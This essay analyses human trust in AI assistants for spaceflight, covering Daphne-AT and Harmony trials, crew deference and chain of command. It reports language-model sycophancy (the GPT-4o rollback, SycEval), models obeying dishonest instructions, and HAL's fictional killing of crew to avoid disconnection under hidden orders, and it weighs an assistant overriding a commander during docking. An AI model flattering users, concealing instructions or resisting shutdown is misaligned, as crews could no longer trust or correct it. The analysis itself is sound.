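The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the assistant had no effect. The first two results are strong for such a small group. The third, a rating of how well participants felt they understood what was going on, has a p-value just above the usual threshold of 0.05, and the university later reported that situation awareness did not change significantly.

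Even with help, the students failed to resolve almost one fault in five. It is unclear from the averages whether they ran out of time, made a mistake in the repair or followed a wrong diagnosis, and these failures have very different implications for trust.

More than 70 percent of the students considered Daphne-AT reliable and trustworthy. They had good reason to, since they had just done better with it than without it. But that comparison doesn't show whether they would have noticed a bad recommendation.

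### Trained crews in HERA

The HERA trial had two phases, described after the first mission in *Virtual Assistant for Anomaly Resolution in Long Duration Exploration Missions* (Selva, Josan and colleagues, 2022). In the first phase, each of the four crew members worked alone on six faults, three with Daphne-AT and three without. In the second, the crew worked together on six more complex faults, again with the assistant for half of them.

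At that point Selva and colleagues wrote, too optimistically, that all results so far showed significant improvements in performance, workload and situation awareness. Their laboratory result for situation awareness had not been statistically significant, and only one crew of four had been through HERA.

Over the whole campaign, Daphne-AT had no significant effect on how long crews took to resolve faults. The participants this time were NASA engineers, pilots and other professionals, who stayed for 45 days at a time. Texas A&M Engineering reports eight crews of four, but conference papers by Poonampreet Josan, who worked on the trial, report four missions and 16 people.

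Selva thinks part of the difference between the HERA and laboratory results comes from training and experience. The researchers had a limited number of faults to present, and the HERA crews had more time with the assistant and more practice at resolving different faults. A crew member who already knows what a rising carbon dioxide reading means and where to find the procedure will gain little from a program that provides this information.

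The small size of the trial may be another reason. If 16 people try a task with and without an assistant, and the assistant has what psychologists conventionally call a medium-sized effect, the study has slightly less than an even chance of detecting it. With 32 people, the chance would be about three in four. A finding of no significant effect therefore does not rule out a modest benefit. In HERA, the physical repair may also have taken up most of the time, so a faster diagnosis would barely change the total.

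Research on air traffic controllers offers some support for Selva's explanation. *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control* found that an AI system's explanations had more effect on less experienced controllers, who were also more willing to adopt the system. Some experienced controllers preferred an AI that gave no explanation.

If familiarity explains the lack of benefit in HERA, the result is less discouraging for a Mars mission than it looks. An astronaut who practised a repair two years ago may be closer in familiarity to the students than to a HERA crew in its sixth week. But Daphne-AT's knowledge comes largely from existing procedures, so it would help little with an unforeseen fault. It would probably be most useful for faults that the manual covers but the crew have forgotten or never practised.

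### How far they trusted Daphne-AT

The students and the HERA crews answered the same questionnaire about trust in automation, which Jiun-Yin Jian and colleagues developed in the late 1990s. People rate 12 statements from 1 to 7. Five are negative (for example, that the system is deceptive) and seven are positive (for example, that it is dependable). *Effects of Using a Virtual Assistant on Human Trust in Automation* (Josan, 2024) reports average scores of 30.7 for the students, 26.0 for HERA crew members working alone, and 30.6 for the same people working as a group.

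The averages are too uncertain to show that experts trust the machine less than novices do, so they also can't show that working together makes up the difference. Each average has a standard error of about 3 points, and a gap of less than 5 points between two groups this small could easily be chance.

The comparison between working alone and working as a group is potentially stronger because it involves the same people. But the group phase came second, so the crews had had longer to get used to Daphne-AT. The faults in that phase were also harder, which may have made Daphne-AT's help more welcome. Crew members also influence each other's opinions, so four similar ratings may not be independent.

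The absolute scores are even harder to interpret, because their meaning depends on how the researchers combined the answers. If 30.7 is the sum of all 12 ratings, with the negative ones reversed, the average student gave about 2.6 out of 7. That would mean distrust, which is hard to reconcile with the 70 percent who called Daphne-AT trustworthy. If the researchers subtracted the negative ratings from the positive ones, the highest possible score is 44, and 30.7 looks fairly favourable. The second method seems more likely, but Josan's summaries do not confirm it.

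### A language model in the Utah desert

Harmony, unlike Daphne-AT, uses a language model and speaks its answers. The user clicks a mouse and asks a question. One program turns the speech into text, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo writes an answer, and another program reads it out. Hilgers, Vanderdonckt and Vatavu (2025), in *Human-AI Interaction in Space*, tested Harmony with seven analog astronauts, four women and three men aged 21 to 31, who spent two weeks at the Mars Desert Research Station in Utah.

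Hilgers and colleagues first built a version of Harmony that could run on the station's own computer. During the mission they switched to GPT-3.5-turbo because it was faster and gave more relevant answers, so Harmony as tested depended on a company's servers, as CIMON had. GPT-3.5-turbo is now an old model, and a current one would probably answer many of the questions better.

The crew used Harmony in four sessions. The first was in an ordinary room a week before the mission, and the other three were at the station on the fourth, eighth and twelfth days. For the last session, the crew were outdoors in heavy equipment and very tired. The researchers gave them situations to ask Harmony about, such as a teammate's dislocated shoulder, a failed water supply, or making pancakes from dehydrated ingredients.

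After each session, the participants rated Harmony on 13 scales from −3 to +3. All the averages stayed above 0.8, the usual threshold for a positive rating. As the mission went on, people found Harmony more attractive and more stimulating, but less useful, less adaptable and less novel, and they felt less in control of it.

Participants' trust in the system's information fell somewhat, while their enjoyment rose. The study measured this trust with a scale called "Trustworthiness of content", which covers whether the information seems accurate and reliable. A separate scale, called "Trust", measures whether people think their data are safe with the system. Scores on it dipped in the first desert session and then climbed well above their starting level. The content scale matters more for a spacecraft crew, because an astronaut who needs a diagnosis depends on the accuracy of the answer.

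Harmony's first answers about water purification, where a mistake could have made someone ill, satisfied only two of the seven participants, while its pancake recipe satisfied all seven. Participants repeatedly doubted what it told them about water and medicine unless they had expertise in the subject and could check the answer. The people who most needed its help lacked the knowledge to judge its answers.

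The participants also scored each answer for quality and confidence. Across the 15 questions, the two scores had a correlation of about −0.5. Water purification had the lowest quality score, 1.9 out of 5, but the second-highest confidence, 69 percent. Taken at face value, this would be very poor calibration, but the confidence score may not have measured what the researchers intended. One chart in the paper labels it as the language model's confidence rather than the user's, and the high figure for water purification does not match the doubts people voiced.

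The changes over the mission are hard to explain because location, fatigue, familiarity and the questions all changed from one session to the next. Participants took longer to speak their questions later in the mission, which Hilgers and colleagues interpret as growing care, but the questions were also longer, averaging about 24 words in the last session compared with 14 in the first set. The study had no second group using Harmony four times in an ordinary room, so nobody can separate the effects of the desert and boredom.

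With only seven participants, changing one person's rating by one point moves the average by 0.14. Hilgers is also listed as a member of the same student mission, so the participants may have been rating a crewmate's project, and people tend to rate a crewmate's work generously.

### What astronauts ask for

For *Advancing Intelligent Personal Assistants for Human Spaceflight*, Bensch, Bensch and Nilsson interviewed three active astronauts, with about 900 days in space between them, and 12 engineers, instructors and scientists, several of whom had worked with CIMON. The interviews lasted about half an hour each and produced four requirements. An assistant should be flexible, be reliable, work without a connection to Earth, and show information as well as speak it.

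One engineer said that things in space operations have to work "ten times out of ten", a stricter reliability standard than the 99 percent in the 2025 survey. Another said that everything his colleagues had tried so far had worked very poorly. An instructor would keep an AI assistant away from spacewalks and use it only in a supporting role until its responses were dependable.

These sceptics were engineers and instructors. The astronauts' quoted remarks are mostly about control over what they see and hear. One would not give up a visual display, because she loses awareness of what is happening around her while she waits for a voice to answer. Another wants to change what his visor shows without asking mission control, since he may have no connection. A third imagines asking the assistant for a map of his route, then telling it to remove the map when it gets in the way. Three astronauts are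 too few to represent the profession, and the researchers chose which of their remarks to print.

Some interviewees also considered who else a crew could ask. An instructor expected that a crew on a spacewalk outside the ISS would always prefer to speak to the person in mission control, because they know and have trained with that person, and thought an AI would only add a risk of misunderstanding. By this reasoning, astronauts may have little interest in using an assistant near Earth, where they could safely learn its weaknesses, and would start to depend on it when Earth was too far away to help.

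The same instructor suggested that an assistant could learn about the crew during training. If it detected that someone always struggled with one step of a procedure, it could show her a video of herself doing that step correctly. Training with the assistant would also give her months to see it make mistakes.

Bensch and colleagues compare five existing systems against the four requirements. One is METIS, a text-based assistant for ground controllers that runs a language model locally and looks up its answers in stored documents and a knowledge graph. METIS does well in the comparison on everything except speech and visual display, but the interviewees did not test it. For reliability, the comparison lists METIS as "designed for transparency and robustness", which is an intention, while it marks CIMON down for what happened when people used it on the station. The comparison also relies on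 design intentions for CORE, a similar system with speech and visual overlays that the researchers are developing further themselves.

### Trust in a scheduling tool

Playbook, a NASA tool that lets crews plan their own day, is much simpler than any of these assistants. Flight controllers currently write astronauts' schedules, and an astronaut who falls behind has to ask them to rearrange the day. In Playbook, astronauts drag activities onto a timeline themselves. The program marks an activity in red if it breaks a rule, for instance if its equipment is unavailable at that time.

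In *The Role of Trust and Usability in Enabling Spaceflight Crew Autonomy*, Marquez, Sullivan and Karasinski report an experiment with 31 people, most of whom had little planning experience. One group scheduled 24 activities in a nearly empty day. The other had to fit the most important activities into a day that was already mostly full. Each participant did their task nine times, working remotely, and then answered the same trust questionnaire as the Daphne-AT participants.

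Trust averaged 5.94 out of 7 and barely differed between the groups. People who were generally inclined to trust automation did not trust Playbook more, and neither did those with more planning experience or a lighter workload. People who found Playbook more attractive, more efficient or easier to learn did tend to trust it more, with correlations of 0.69, 0.64 and 0.41 respectively.

Subtracting Playbook's negative ratings from its positive ones gives a score of about 31. That would be nearly the same as the students' score for Daphne-AT, if Josan calculated that score the same way.

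Marquez and colleagues conclude that usability may play a large part in how people learn to trust such a tool, and suggest that user-friendly features could help to calibrate trust. The conclusion is plausible, though people who like a program may rate it highly on everything, particularly when they answer both questionnaires in one sitting. The suggestion about calibration does not follow. Playbook worked reliably throughout, so high trust was warranted and nobody had an opportunity to trust it too much. A pleasant design that raises trust in a good tool may well raise trust in a bad one too, much as a human-like face did in de Visser's experiments.

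To test this, researchers would need to give one group a version of Playbook that occasionally failed to mark a broken rule, give another group a version with the same flaw that was also ugly and awkward to use, and compare which group noticed the failures first.

### Do explanations help?

Interviewees told Bensch and colleagues that they wanted to know where a recommendation came from and how sure the system was. In *Effect of Explanations in AI-Assisted Anomaly Treatment for Human Spaceflight Missions* (2022), the Daphne-AT researchers Dutta, Josan and colleagues gave participants only a diagnosis and recommendation in one session, and a diagnosis with reasons in the other. They argue that explanations may establish trust and make a crew more likely to follow the advice.

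That is a reasonable aim only if the advice is right. A good explanation should make a crew less willing to follow a bad diagnosis, for example by showing that the diagnosis relies on a single sensor.

*Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?* comes closer to testing this. Participants diagnosed spacecraft faults with an AI's help, and in half the scenarios the evidence left more doubt about the cause. The researchers measured performance, trust and reliance separately, as well as satisfaction and self-confidence. Results were worse when the diagnosis was uncertain, but the more advanced explanations improved performance particularly in those cases.

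This is the best evidence from a spaceflight task that explanations improve people's performance as well as pleasing them. The result makes sense, because a clear-cut diagnosis needs little explaining. Participants may have performed better because their trust became better calibrated, meaning they could more easily tell good recommendations from bad ones. But they may instead have followed the AI more often when it happened to be right, which would not protect them when it was wrong.

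The experienced air traffic controllers who preferred an AI that gave no explanations may have been right for their own purposes, since explanations take time to read, or they may have been reluctant to change how they work. Several interviewees also wanted a spaceflight assistant to be brief. A designer who relied only on such preferences might leave out explanations that would help in uncertain cases.

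*Comprehensive Evaluation of Explanation Types in a Spaceflight-Relevant Human-Autonomy Teaming Task* (Boyer, Robinson and colleagues, published online June 2026) compares types of explanation in a simulator where the situation keeps changing. It measures performance, workload, trust, situation awareness and preference separately, so it can show whether the explanation people prefer is the one that helps them. This matters because a crew would probably be allowed to choose.

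### Evidence about reliance

None of the participants in the Daphne-AT trials used the assistant enough to know how reliable it was. Each HERA crew member used it on three faults alone and three with the group. Even if it was right all six times, a crew member could not rule out an error rate of 39 percent with 95 percent confidence. The students had even less evidence, since they saw only five faults. The ratings reflect participants' impressions of the program after this brief use. A crew two months into a voyage would have more evidence and might think quite differently.

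The trust questionnaires also don't record how people used the assistant. A student who gave Daphne-AT a high score may have followed its first suggestion without looking at the readings, or may have checked every reading and found nothing wrong. On a real ship, the first habit would be dangerous and the second would be slow.

A better method is to let people check the machine and count how often they do. *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures* describes a task in which a program examines satellite data for signs of ground troops. Participants could accept its answer or ask to review the evidence, including how confident the program was. They did not know that it was right 84 percent of the time in one condition and 67 percent in the other. Someone with well-calibrated trust should review the evidence more often when the program is less reliable,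 and researchers can observe this regardless of what she writes on a form.

Researchers could do the same in HERA. Daphne-AT could diagnose a sensor fault a few times when the filter was actually clogged, and the researchers could record whether the crew opened the filter to check. The test would need to run over many weeks and include some faults the crew had practised and some they had not. HERA's volunteers are the closest to astronauts in any of these trials, and they already live there for 45 days.

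## Rank, obedience and the right to object

An assistant can defer to its commander by obeying her orders or by telling her she is right. It can do either without the other, for example by carrying out an order it has objected to. A space agency that asks for a deferential assistant therefore has to specify when the assistant should obey, agree, report a disagreement or refuse.

### A docking at three times the speed limit

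Suppose an AI assistant is steering a ship towards a space station. The ship is 30 metres away and closing at 0.30 metres a second, so it will make contact in 100 seconds. The docking limit is 0.10 metres a second. The assistant's laser and camera both measure the speed correctly, but the commander thinks the readings are wrong because the approach looks normal through the window, and she orders the assistant to continue.

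At three times the speed limit, the ship would hit the station with nine times the energy it would have at the limit. If its thrusters can slow it by 0.01 metres per second every second, it needs 20 seconds and 4 metres to slow to the limit. The crew can wait about 86 seconds before they have to start braking.

| Braking starts after | Distance left | Speed at contact |
|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 12 m | 0.10 m/s |
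| 86 seconds | 4.2 m | 0.10 m/s |
| 90 seconds | 3 m | 0.17 m/s |
| 95 seconds | 1.5 m | 0.24 m/s |
| Never | 0 m | 0.30 m/s |

If the assistant obeys in silence, the ship arrives at 0.30. The commander may well take the silence as a sign that nothing is wrong. After a damaging impact, she would learn from the log that the assistant had the correct speed and did not report it, and she would have good reason to stop trusting it. It would be worse if the docking ring survived by luck, because she might then trust the assistant more than before.

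If the assistant agrees with the commander that the readings are probably wrong, the collision still happens, but the crew has lost a warning. A second astronaut who had noticed the speed might now keep quiet, since the commander and the assistant seem to have settled the matter. The commander would probably trust the assistant more until the collision.

The assistant can report its disagreement in about five seconds by telling her that the speed is 0.30, that two instruments agree, and that she has about 80 seconds to start braking. The same report after 95 seconds would be almost useless. She keeps the decision and can look at the camera picture herself. If she confirms the order, the assistant can still carry it out. The interruption may irritate her, especially if the instruments are wrong, but either way she will have learned something about the assistant's evidence.

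An assistant that only stopped helping would not prevent the impact, because nothing slows a ship in space unless its thrusters fire. The ship would keep drifting in at 0.30 with nobody lining up the ports. To prevent the impact, the assistant would have to brake against the commander's order, which means taking control of the ship.

If the assistant takes 0.20 off the speed and its readings are right, the ship docks safely. If the commander was right that the speed was 0.10, the ship backs away from the station at 0.10, and the crew loses some propellant and one attempt. A mistaken refusal would therefore do much less harm than mistaken obedience here, though not in every case. The commander might still trust the assistant less after a correct refusal, because she would not know when it would next take over.

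Agreeing on the rule beforehand would deal with much of that worry. Hobbs and Li describe an arrangement called run time assurance, in which a simple program that engineers fully understand monitors the commands of a pilot or a neural network. It changes a command only when necessary to keep the craft within safety limits. One example is the F-16's ground-collision system, which always makes the same manoeuvre, rolling the wings level and pulling up.

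A crew could likewise agree before launch that the assistant will warn them at once and brake after 80 seconds if nobody responds. The assistant would then be following the crew's earlier decision when it brakes. The agreement would also have to cover what the assistant should do if the commander responds and tells it to carry on.

### Tenerife, 1977

People often fail to report a disagreement because of the authority gradient, the difference in power between a leader and a subordinate. The standard example is the collision of two Boeing 747s on a cloud-covered runway at Tenerife, in the Canary Islands, which killed 583 people on 27 March 1977. *Boeing 747-206B and Boeing 747-121*, a study of the accident by the US Federal Aviation Administration, includes a cockpit transcript from the KLM aircraft that was taking off.

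At first, the KLM co-pilot pointed out that they had no clearance from air traffic control, and the captain told him to ask for it. The controller then gave them a route to fly after take-off, but not permission to take off. While the co-pilot was still reading the route back, the captain opened the throttles. The co-pilot did not object this time. He ended his message with "we are now at take-off", and the controller did not realise that the aircraft was moving.

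A few seconds later the flight engineer heard the crew of the other aircraft, a Pan Am 747, promise to report when they had left the runway. He asked, "Is he not clear, then?" The captain didn't catch the question, so the engineer asked again, and the captain answered with an emphatic "Oh, yes." Neither of the junior men said any more, and the two aircraft collided about 13 seconds later.

*Secretary of Aviation Report On Tenerife Crash* (1978), by Spain's Secretary of Civil Aviation, lists that emphatic answer and the captain's decision to take off without clearance as parts of the fundamental cause. The investigators suggested that his "great prestige" may have made it hard for the others to imagine him making such a mistake.

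Investigators of the 1977 Tenerife collision wrote that the KLM captain's prestige had "perhaps" kept his crew from objecting further. New Dutch limits on working hours also meant that he could face prosecution if the flight ran late, low cloud was reducing visibility, and two overlapping radio messages had produced a whistle that made a vital warning hard to hear. All three men in the KLM cockpit died, so nobody could ask the flight engineer whether he was deferring to the captain or simply believed him.

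The flight engineer had phrased his disagreement as a question, so the captain could dismiss it with one word. A direct statement such as "Stop, he's still on the runway" would have been much harder to dismiss. An AI assistant would make the same mistake if it politely asked a commander whether she was happy with the docking speed.

### Teaching crews to speak up

At a NASA workshop in 1979, researchers presented evidence that most of the human error in airline crashes came from failures of communication, decision-making and leadership. *The Evolution of Crew Resource Management Training in Commercial Aviation* (Helmreich, Merritt and Wilhelm) traces the airlines' training programmes to that meeting. United Airlines started the first comprehensive US course in 1981. Investigators of a United crash in 1978 had blamed the captain for ignoring his crew's input and the flight engineer for not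 being assertive enough.

The early courses therefore taught juniors to assert themselves and captains to be less authoritarian. Some pilots dismissed them as "charm school". Later courses were more practical and covered more on briefings and decision-making in flight, and many airlines began to train pilots and cabin crew together.

Crashes are too rare to show whether the training prevents them, but observers on ordinary flights have found that it changes how crews behave if it includes simulator practice and regular refreshers. But Helmreich and colleagues also report that a few pilots at every airline reject it, and that remedial courses have done little for them. Pilots' acceptance of its basic ideas declined over several years, even with refreshers. A Mars crew might most need the training two years after its last course on Earth.

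The US courses also worked badly in some other countries, particularly where people see questioning a superior as disrespectful. Pilots from those cultures, and from cultures that prefer firm rules, also tended to question automation less. Members of an international crew may therefore arrive with different ideas about contradicting a commander or a machine.

### An adviser with no career to lose

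A flight engineer may keep quiet because he fears for his job, admires the captain, or assumes the expert must be right. An AI system has no job to lose, and its designers can make it report a docking speed to a commander exactly as it would to a trainee.

But a machine with nothing to fear will not necessarily object to an order. In 2025 Nils Köbis and colleagues published experiments in which people could profit by having a language model or a human agent cheat for them. The models followed openly dishonest instructions more often than the human agents did, though explicit prohibitions reduced this.

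The authority gradient can also still lead a commander to dismiss an objection. At Tenerife the flight engineer did ask, and the captain brushed him off. A machine may be even easier to brush off, because the commander can decide that a sensor is faulty. Anderson's *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in Human-Rated Spacecraft Systems for Long Duration Spaceflight Missions* (2026) quotes a participant in the 2025 survey of professional and analog astronauts, who would not trust an AI "implicitly or over the experience of my crew".

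Another respondent thinks that an AI's lack of feeling makes it less trustworthy. People generally feel bad about their mistakes and try to do better, the respondent argues, whereas an AI can only imitate this and so can never be trusted to improve. That goes too far, since engineers can correct a program that feels nothing. But a human colleague who contradicts the commander takes a risk, which suggests that he is fairly sure of himself. A machine takes no such risk, so the commander learns nothing from its objection alone, and it has to show her the readings.

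An AI that raises objections might also make it easier for the humans to object. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to compare the lengths of lines after the rest of their group had deliberately given a wrong answer. When one other person gave the right answer, participants went along with the group only about a quarter as often. An assistant that reads out the speed might support a nervous co-pilot in the same way. The crew might instead leave all objections to the assistant and say nothing when it misses something. No spaceflight study seems to have tested either possibility.

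### When the assistant agrees

An AI system can learn to please people without fearing them. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and users soon noticed that it was praising bad ideas and endorsing doubtful decisions. The company began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

OpenAI said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened another signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but the company released it because its standard tests looked good and the users who tried it seemed to like it.

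A space agency could easily make the same mistake. If engineers adjusted an assistant according to the crew's ratings after each session, it might learn to agree with whoever was rating it. If they gave the commander's ratings extra weight, it might learn to agree with her in particular.

*SycEval* (2025) tested how often three models gave in when researchers challenged their answers to questions about mathematics and medicine. They gave in 58 percent of the time, moving to a correct answer in about 44 percent of all cases and to a wrong one in about 15 percent. When an assistant gives in to a commander, she therefore cannot tell from that alone whether she has corrected its mistake or talked it out of the right answer.

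There is good evidence that people like being agreed with. In another study from 2025, Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, those who received agreeable answers about personal conflicts rated the answers more highly and trusted the AI more. They also became surer that they were right and less willing to make amends. Because such conflicts rarely have a correct answer, the study is better evidence about trust than about accuracy.

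In 2026, Rafael Batista and Thomas Griffiths tested accuracy by asking 557 people to discover a hidden rule about numbers with an AI's help. An agreeable AI tended to offer examples that fitted a participant's guess, so people rarely found the rule but became more confident. Participants given examples chosen without regard to their guess found the rule about five times as often. An ordinary chatbot did roughly as much harm as one told to be agreeable.

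People may not notice the harm either. In a small study by Jessica Bo and colleagues, 24 novices looked for faults in machine-learning programs. They were less likely to correct their misconceptions when they used a more sycophantic chatbot, and most didn't notice that it was too agreeable.

Agreeing with users can also reduce their trust. In a 2024 experiment by María Victoria Carro, people who could check the answers trusted a sycophantic chatbot less than an ordinary one. Yuan Sun and Ting Wang found in 2025 that a chatbot that moved towards the user's opinion gained trust if its manner was neutral, but lost trust if it was also full of compliments, apparently because it seemed fake.

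These studies suggest that a chatbot's agreement can raise trust while lowering accuracy, mostly when people can't check the answer and the flattery isn't obvious. A commander with a failed pump and a theory about the cause would be in that position. But none of the participants were astronauts, and they used the chatbots only briefly. Companies have since replaced many of the models, so the exact rates may no longer hold.

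An agency could test its own assistant fairly easily by giving it the same pump readings once with no theory, once with a wrong theory from a junior engineer, and once with the same wrong theory from the commander. The diagnosis should be the same every time.

One potential crew member quoted by Anderson would welcome an assistant that contradicts people. The respondent wants it to know the user's strengths and point out "intellectual and operational blind spots" before decisions. Crew members may find this harder to welcome during a docking than when answering a survey.

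### Taking orders from a machine

People will also obey machines, up to a point. *Placing robots in positions of authority* (Cormier, Newman and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which either a man or a small humanoid robot supervised volunteers as they renamed computer files, a very boring task. The supervisor urged anyone who wanted to stop to continue. According to IEEE Spectrum's *study suggests that you will obey your future robot boss*, 46 percent of those supervised by the robot kept going for the full 80 minutes after indicating that they wanted to quit, compared with 86 percent of those supervised by the man. The experiment was small, with fewer than 30 participants.

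The World Economic Forum's *Can robots be managers, too?* (2014) describes how volunteers argued with the robot and offered it compromises. Some reported afterwards that they had continued even though they thought it might be broken. They knew they could leave at any time. Their obedience therefore doesn't show that they trusted the robot. They may have obeyed out of politeness or to avoid spoiling the experiment.

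Later experiments broadly support these findings. In *Please continue, we need more data* (2016), Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues found that about half of participants kept working for a robot after saying they wanted to stop. The researchers found no effect from the robot's physical form or apparent autonomy, and suggest that its perceived authority may matter more. In 2025, Konrad Maj and colleagues in Poland reported that 63 percent of participants obeyed a humanoid robot, compared with 75 percent who obeyed a human. Participants also worked much more slowly for the robot.

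If authority depends mainly on the role, an agency may give an assistant a lot of power just by telling a crew to obey it during a fire. But the evidence comes from volunteers who were in no danger, and an astronaut who doubted the assistant's instructions in a real fire would have a much stronger reason to disobey.

People may be more willing to disobey wrong orders from a machine than from a human. In four experiments with 1,701 participants, Lukas Lanz, Roman Briker and Fabiola Gerpott found that people followed unethical instructions from an AI supervisor less often than the same instructions from a human one. That is somewhat reassuring, but the reluctance might extend to good instructions that look harsh, such as an order to seal off a leaking module.

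### What military specialists want

Soldiers and sailors have firmer views about rank than most laboratory volunteers. McCarthy, Asiala and colleagues (2023) surveyed 12 employees of the company Sonalysts with military backgrounds and experience of command and control for *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams*. The questions were about a simulated environment for research on human-AI teams, so the answers are not directly about real operations.

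Ten of the 12 respondents agreed that autonomous teammates must be able to follow a chain of command, and one disagreed. One survey comment was that such a teammate should not be "constrained by chain of command issues" unless it was in fully automatic mode. Eight respondents rejected the idea that people and machines should have interchangeable roles.

Eleven also agreed that an autonomous teammate must be able to accept guidance from its teammates as priorities change. A junior teammate's guidance might contradict the commander's order, and McCarthy and colleagues did not ask which should take precedence. None of their 11 statements about autonomous teammates concerned objecting to or refusing an order. The closest, which nine agreed with, was that a machine should warn people when it is likely to fail.

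The specialists had little or no experience with autonomous agents and had used nothing close to a machine teammate. Their answers are best read as what people with a military background expect before they have worked with one. Some astronauts share that background and may start with similar expectations.

### "Redemption II"

In the 1991 *Star Trek: The Next Generation* episode "Redemption II", Captain Picard puts the android Data in command of the *Sutherland* because he is short of officers for a fleet that is trying to detect hidden Romulan ships. The ship's first officer, Christopher Hobson, immediately asks for a transfer because he does not believe an android can be a good captain. Data turns down the request, and Hobson goes on questioning his orders.

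Hobson thinks that certain kinds of being are unsuited to certain jobs. He has seen no failure by Data and doesn't claim that Data lacks skill. A list of Data's successes would not answer his objection, just as a perfect safety record would not have reconciled the Mercury astronauts to being passengers. In Mayer and colleagues' terms, high ability does not by itself settle doubts about benevolence or integrity, so a first officer may admire an android's calculations and still wonder whether it would care if the crew died.

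Data eventually raises his voice and threatens to relieve Hobson of duty, and Hobson carries out the order. The plan works, exposing the Romulan ships. Data has gained Hobson's obedience but less clearly his trust, since the threat alone would have produced the same behaviour.

The scene also shows why a right to object is awkward in practice. Hobson presses his objection, which the flight engineer at Tenerife failed to do, but he is wrong. A captain needs to hear objections without knowing in advance which are good, and some will come from people who simply don't want a machine in charge.

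Data has also disobeyed an order. Picard had told the fleet to regroup elsewhere, but Data stayed because he had found signs of the hidden ships. He later offers to accept punishment, but Picard praises him and says Starfleet does not want officers who follow orders blindly. The story is a poor guide for spacecraft designers because the writers made sure Data was right. A real agency would have to decide how much disobedience to allow without knowing the outcome.

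### When the commander and the ground disagree

Telling an AI assistant to respect the chain of command does not help much when those giving the orders disagree. In October 1968 Wally Schirra, who commanded Apollo 7 and had a bad cold, put off a television broadcast over the objections of mission control. An assistant that controlled the camera would have had to disobey either him or mission control. Schirra later insisted that the crew return to Earth without their helmets because he feared that the pressure change would damage their ears. None of the three men flew in space again, although Schirra had already decided to retire.

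Under the present rules, the flight director's plan normally prevails, but the commander can depart from it when immediate safety is at stake. An assistant that followed these rules would have started the broadcast. The helmet dispute is harder to settle because both sides were arguing about safety. Houston worried about a loss of cabin pressure and Schirra about burst eardrums. If the assistant decided which danger was the real emergency, it would in effect be choosing whose orders to follow.

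A ship's distance from Earth is a reason to give its commander more authority over the AI assistant than mission control has. With a one-way delay of 20 minutes, an order from Earth is based on information that is at least 40 minutes old when it reaches the ship. An assistant that carried out the order automatically might open a valve that the crew had closed for good reason half an hour earlier.

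If the commander and the ground give conflicting orders, it might be sensible for the assistant to tell both of them, show the commander how old the ground's information is, and act on neither order until they agree. If there is no time for that, it would follow the commander. The weakness is that it would also follow a commander who was ill or confused, possibly until Earth heard about it and replied. The rest of the crew would have to notice and act, as they would without an assistant.

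### HAL's secret

All this assumes that the crew knows what mission control has told the AI. In Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), HAL 9000, the computer that runs a ship bound for Jupiter, knows that the mission is to investigate signs of an alien intelligence. The mission's planners have kept this from Dave Bowman and Frank Poole, the two astronauts who are awake.

HAL predicts that part of the ship's antenna control will fail, but the astronauts find nothing wrong with it. Mission control concludes that HAL has made a mistake. Bowman and Poole go into a sealed pod, where HAL can't hear them, to discuss disconnecting it, but HAL reads their lips. It then kills Poole and three hibernating crew members, and Bowman shuts it down.

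The film leaves HAL's reasons fairly open. Arthur C. Clarke, who wrote the screenplay with Kubrick, was more explicit in his novels, where HAL's orders to keep the secret conflict with its basic purpose of processing information accurately without concealing anything. On that account, HAL acts as it does because people have given it instructions it cannot follow together, and have hidden one of them from the only people who might have noticed the problem, not because it is rebelling.

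The respondent in Anderson's survey who wanted help with blind spots also raises HAL, and calls the description of its error realistic. The respondent worries that "hidden or conflicting system prompts", the standing instructions that developers give a language model, could affect everything the model says or controls. The recent examples given are reported trouble with the instructions for xAI's chatbot Grok and OpenAI's withdrawal of its flattering model. The second fits less well, because OpenAI blamed the model's training rather than a hidden instruction.

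A person can share this concern without expecting an AI to commit murder. Suppose controllers told an assistant not to worry the crew about a weakening heat shield, but its general instructions were to answer questions honestly. If the commander asked about the shield, the assistant would have to disobey one of these instructions. If she later learned that it had misled her, she could no longer assume that its silence on any subject meant all was well. She might reasonably stop trusting the controllers too.

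The simplest safeguard is to let the commander read every standing instruction the assistant has received. Some information would still need to stay private. An astronaut who tells a medical assistant about depression may not want the commander to know, and if the assistant repeats it, the other astronauts will probably stop confiding in it. The assistant could keep the details private without lying by saying that it holds medical information it will not share. The crew and the agency would have to agree before launch on when a danger to the ship overrides that privacy, and the astronaut should know the answer before confiding in the assistant.

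## Emotions shown by machines and felt by crews

Some designers hope that astronauts with depression will talk to a machine about it. Space crews have emotional trouble, though most of what they report is mild. *Automated Psychotherapy in a Spaceflight Environment* (Smith, 2024) counts 34 behavioural problems among the 208 people who flew on 89 space shuttle missions. At least 24 crew members have taken psychiatric medication in flight. In 1985 a Soyuz mission ended 60 percent earlier than planned, apparently because of the crew's mood and performance.

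Loeffler (2023), in *Deep space missions will test astronauts' mental health. Could AI companions help?*, reports a rate of 0.11 problems per 14-day shuttle mission, most often anxiety or annoyance. If that rate is per person and stayed the same throughout a two-and-a-half-year trip to Mars and back, a crew of four would have nearly 30 such problems. The true figure could easily be higher or lower, because shuttle crews were busy and their missions were short, and astronauts probably didn't tell the ground everything.

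A Mars crew would also have few people to turn to. The communication delay makes a conversation with a psychologist on Earth impossible. A crewmate could train as a therapist, but Smith points out that therapist and patient would also be colleagues who could not avoid each other, and psychologists' ethical code warns against such double relationships.

Judith-Irina Buchheim, a Munich researcher who has worked on CIMON, thinks astronauts' self-image is another obstacle. In Digital Trends' *How do we help astronauts deal with isolation?*, she says they have spent years proving their resilience and don't like to report stress or loneliness, even on a questionnaire. A commander who is afraid may not want her crew to know. Buchheim suggests that she could tell CIMON, which has no place in the hierarchy, and keep the files like a diary. Confiding in CIMON might also help someone whose views the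 other crew members ignore.

According to *Virtual Reality and Artificial Intelligence as Psychological Countermeasures in Space* (2025), Gushin and Ryumin propose a companion voice assistant that would play games, present the news and listen supportively while monitoring astronauts' emotions through their speech and faces.

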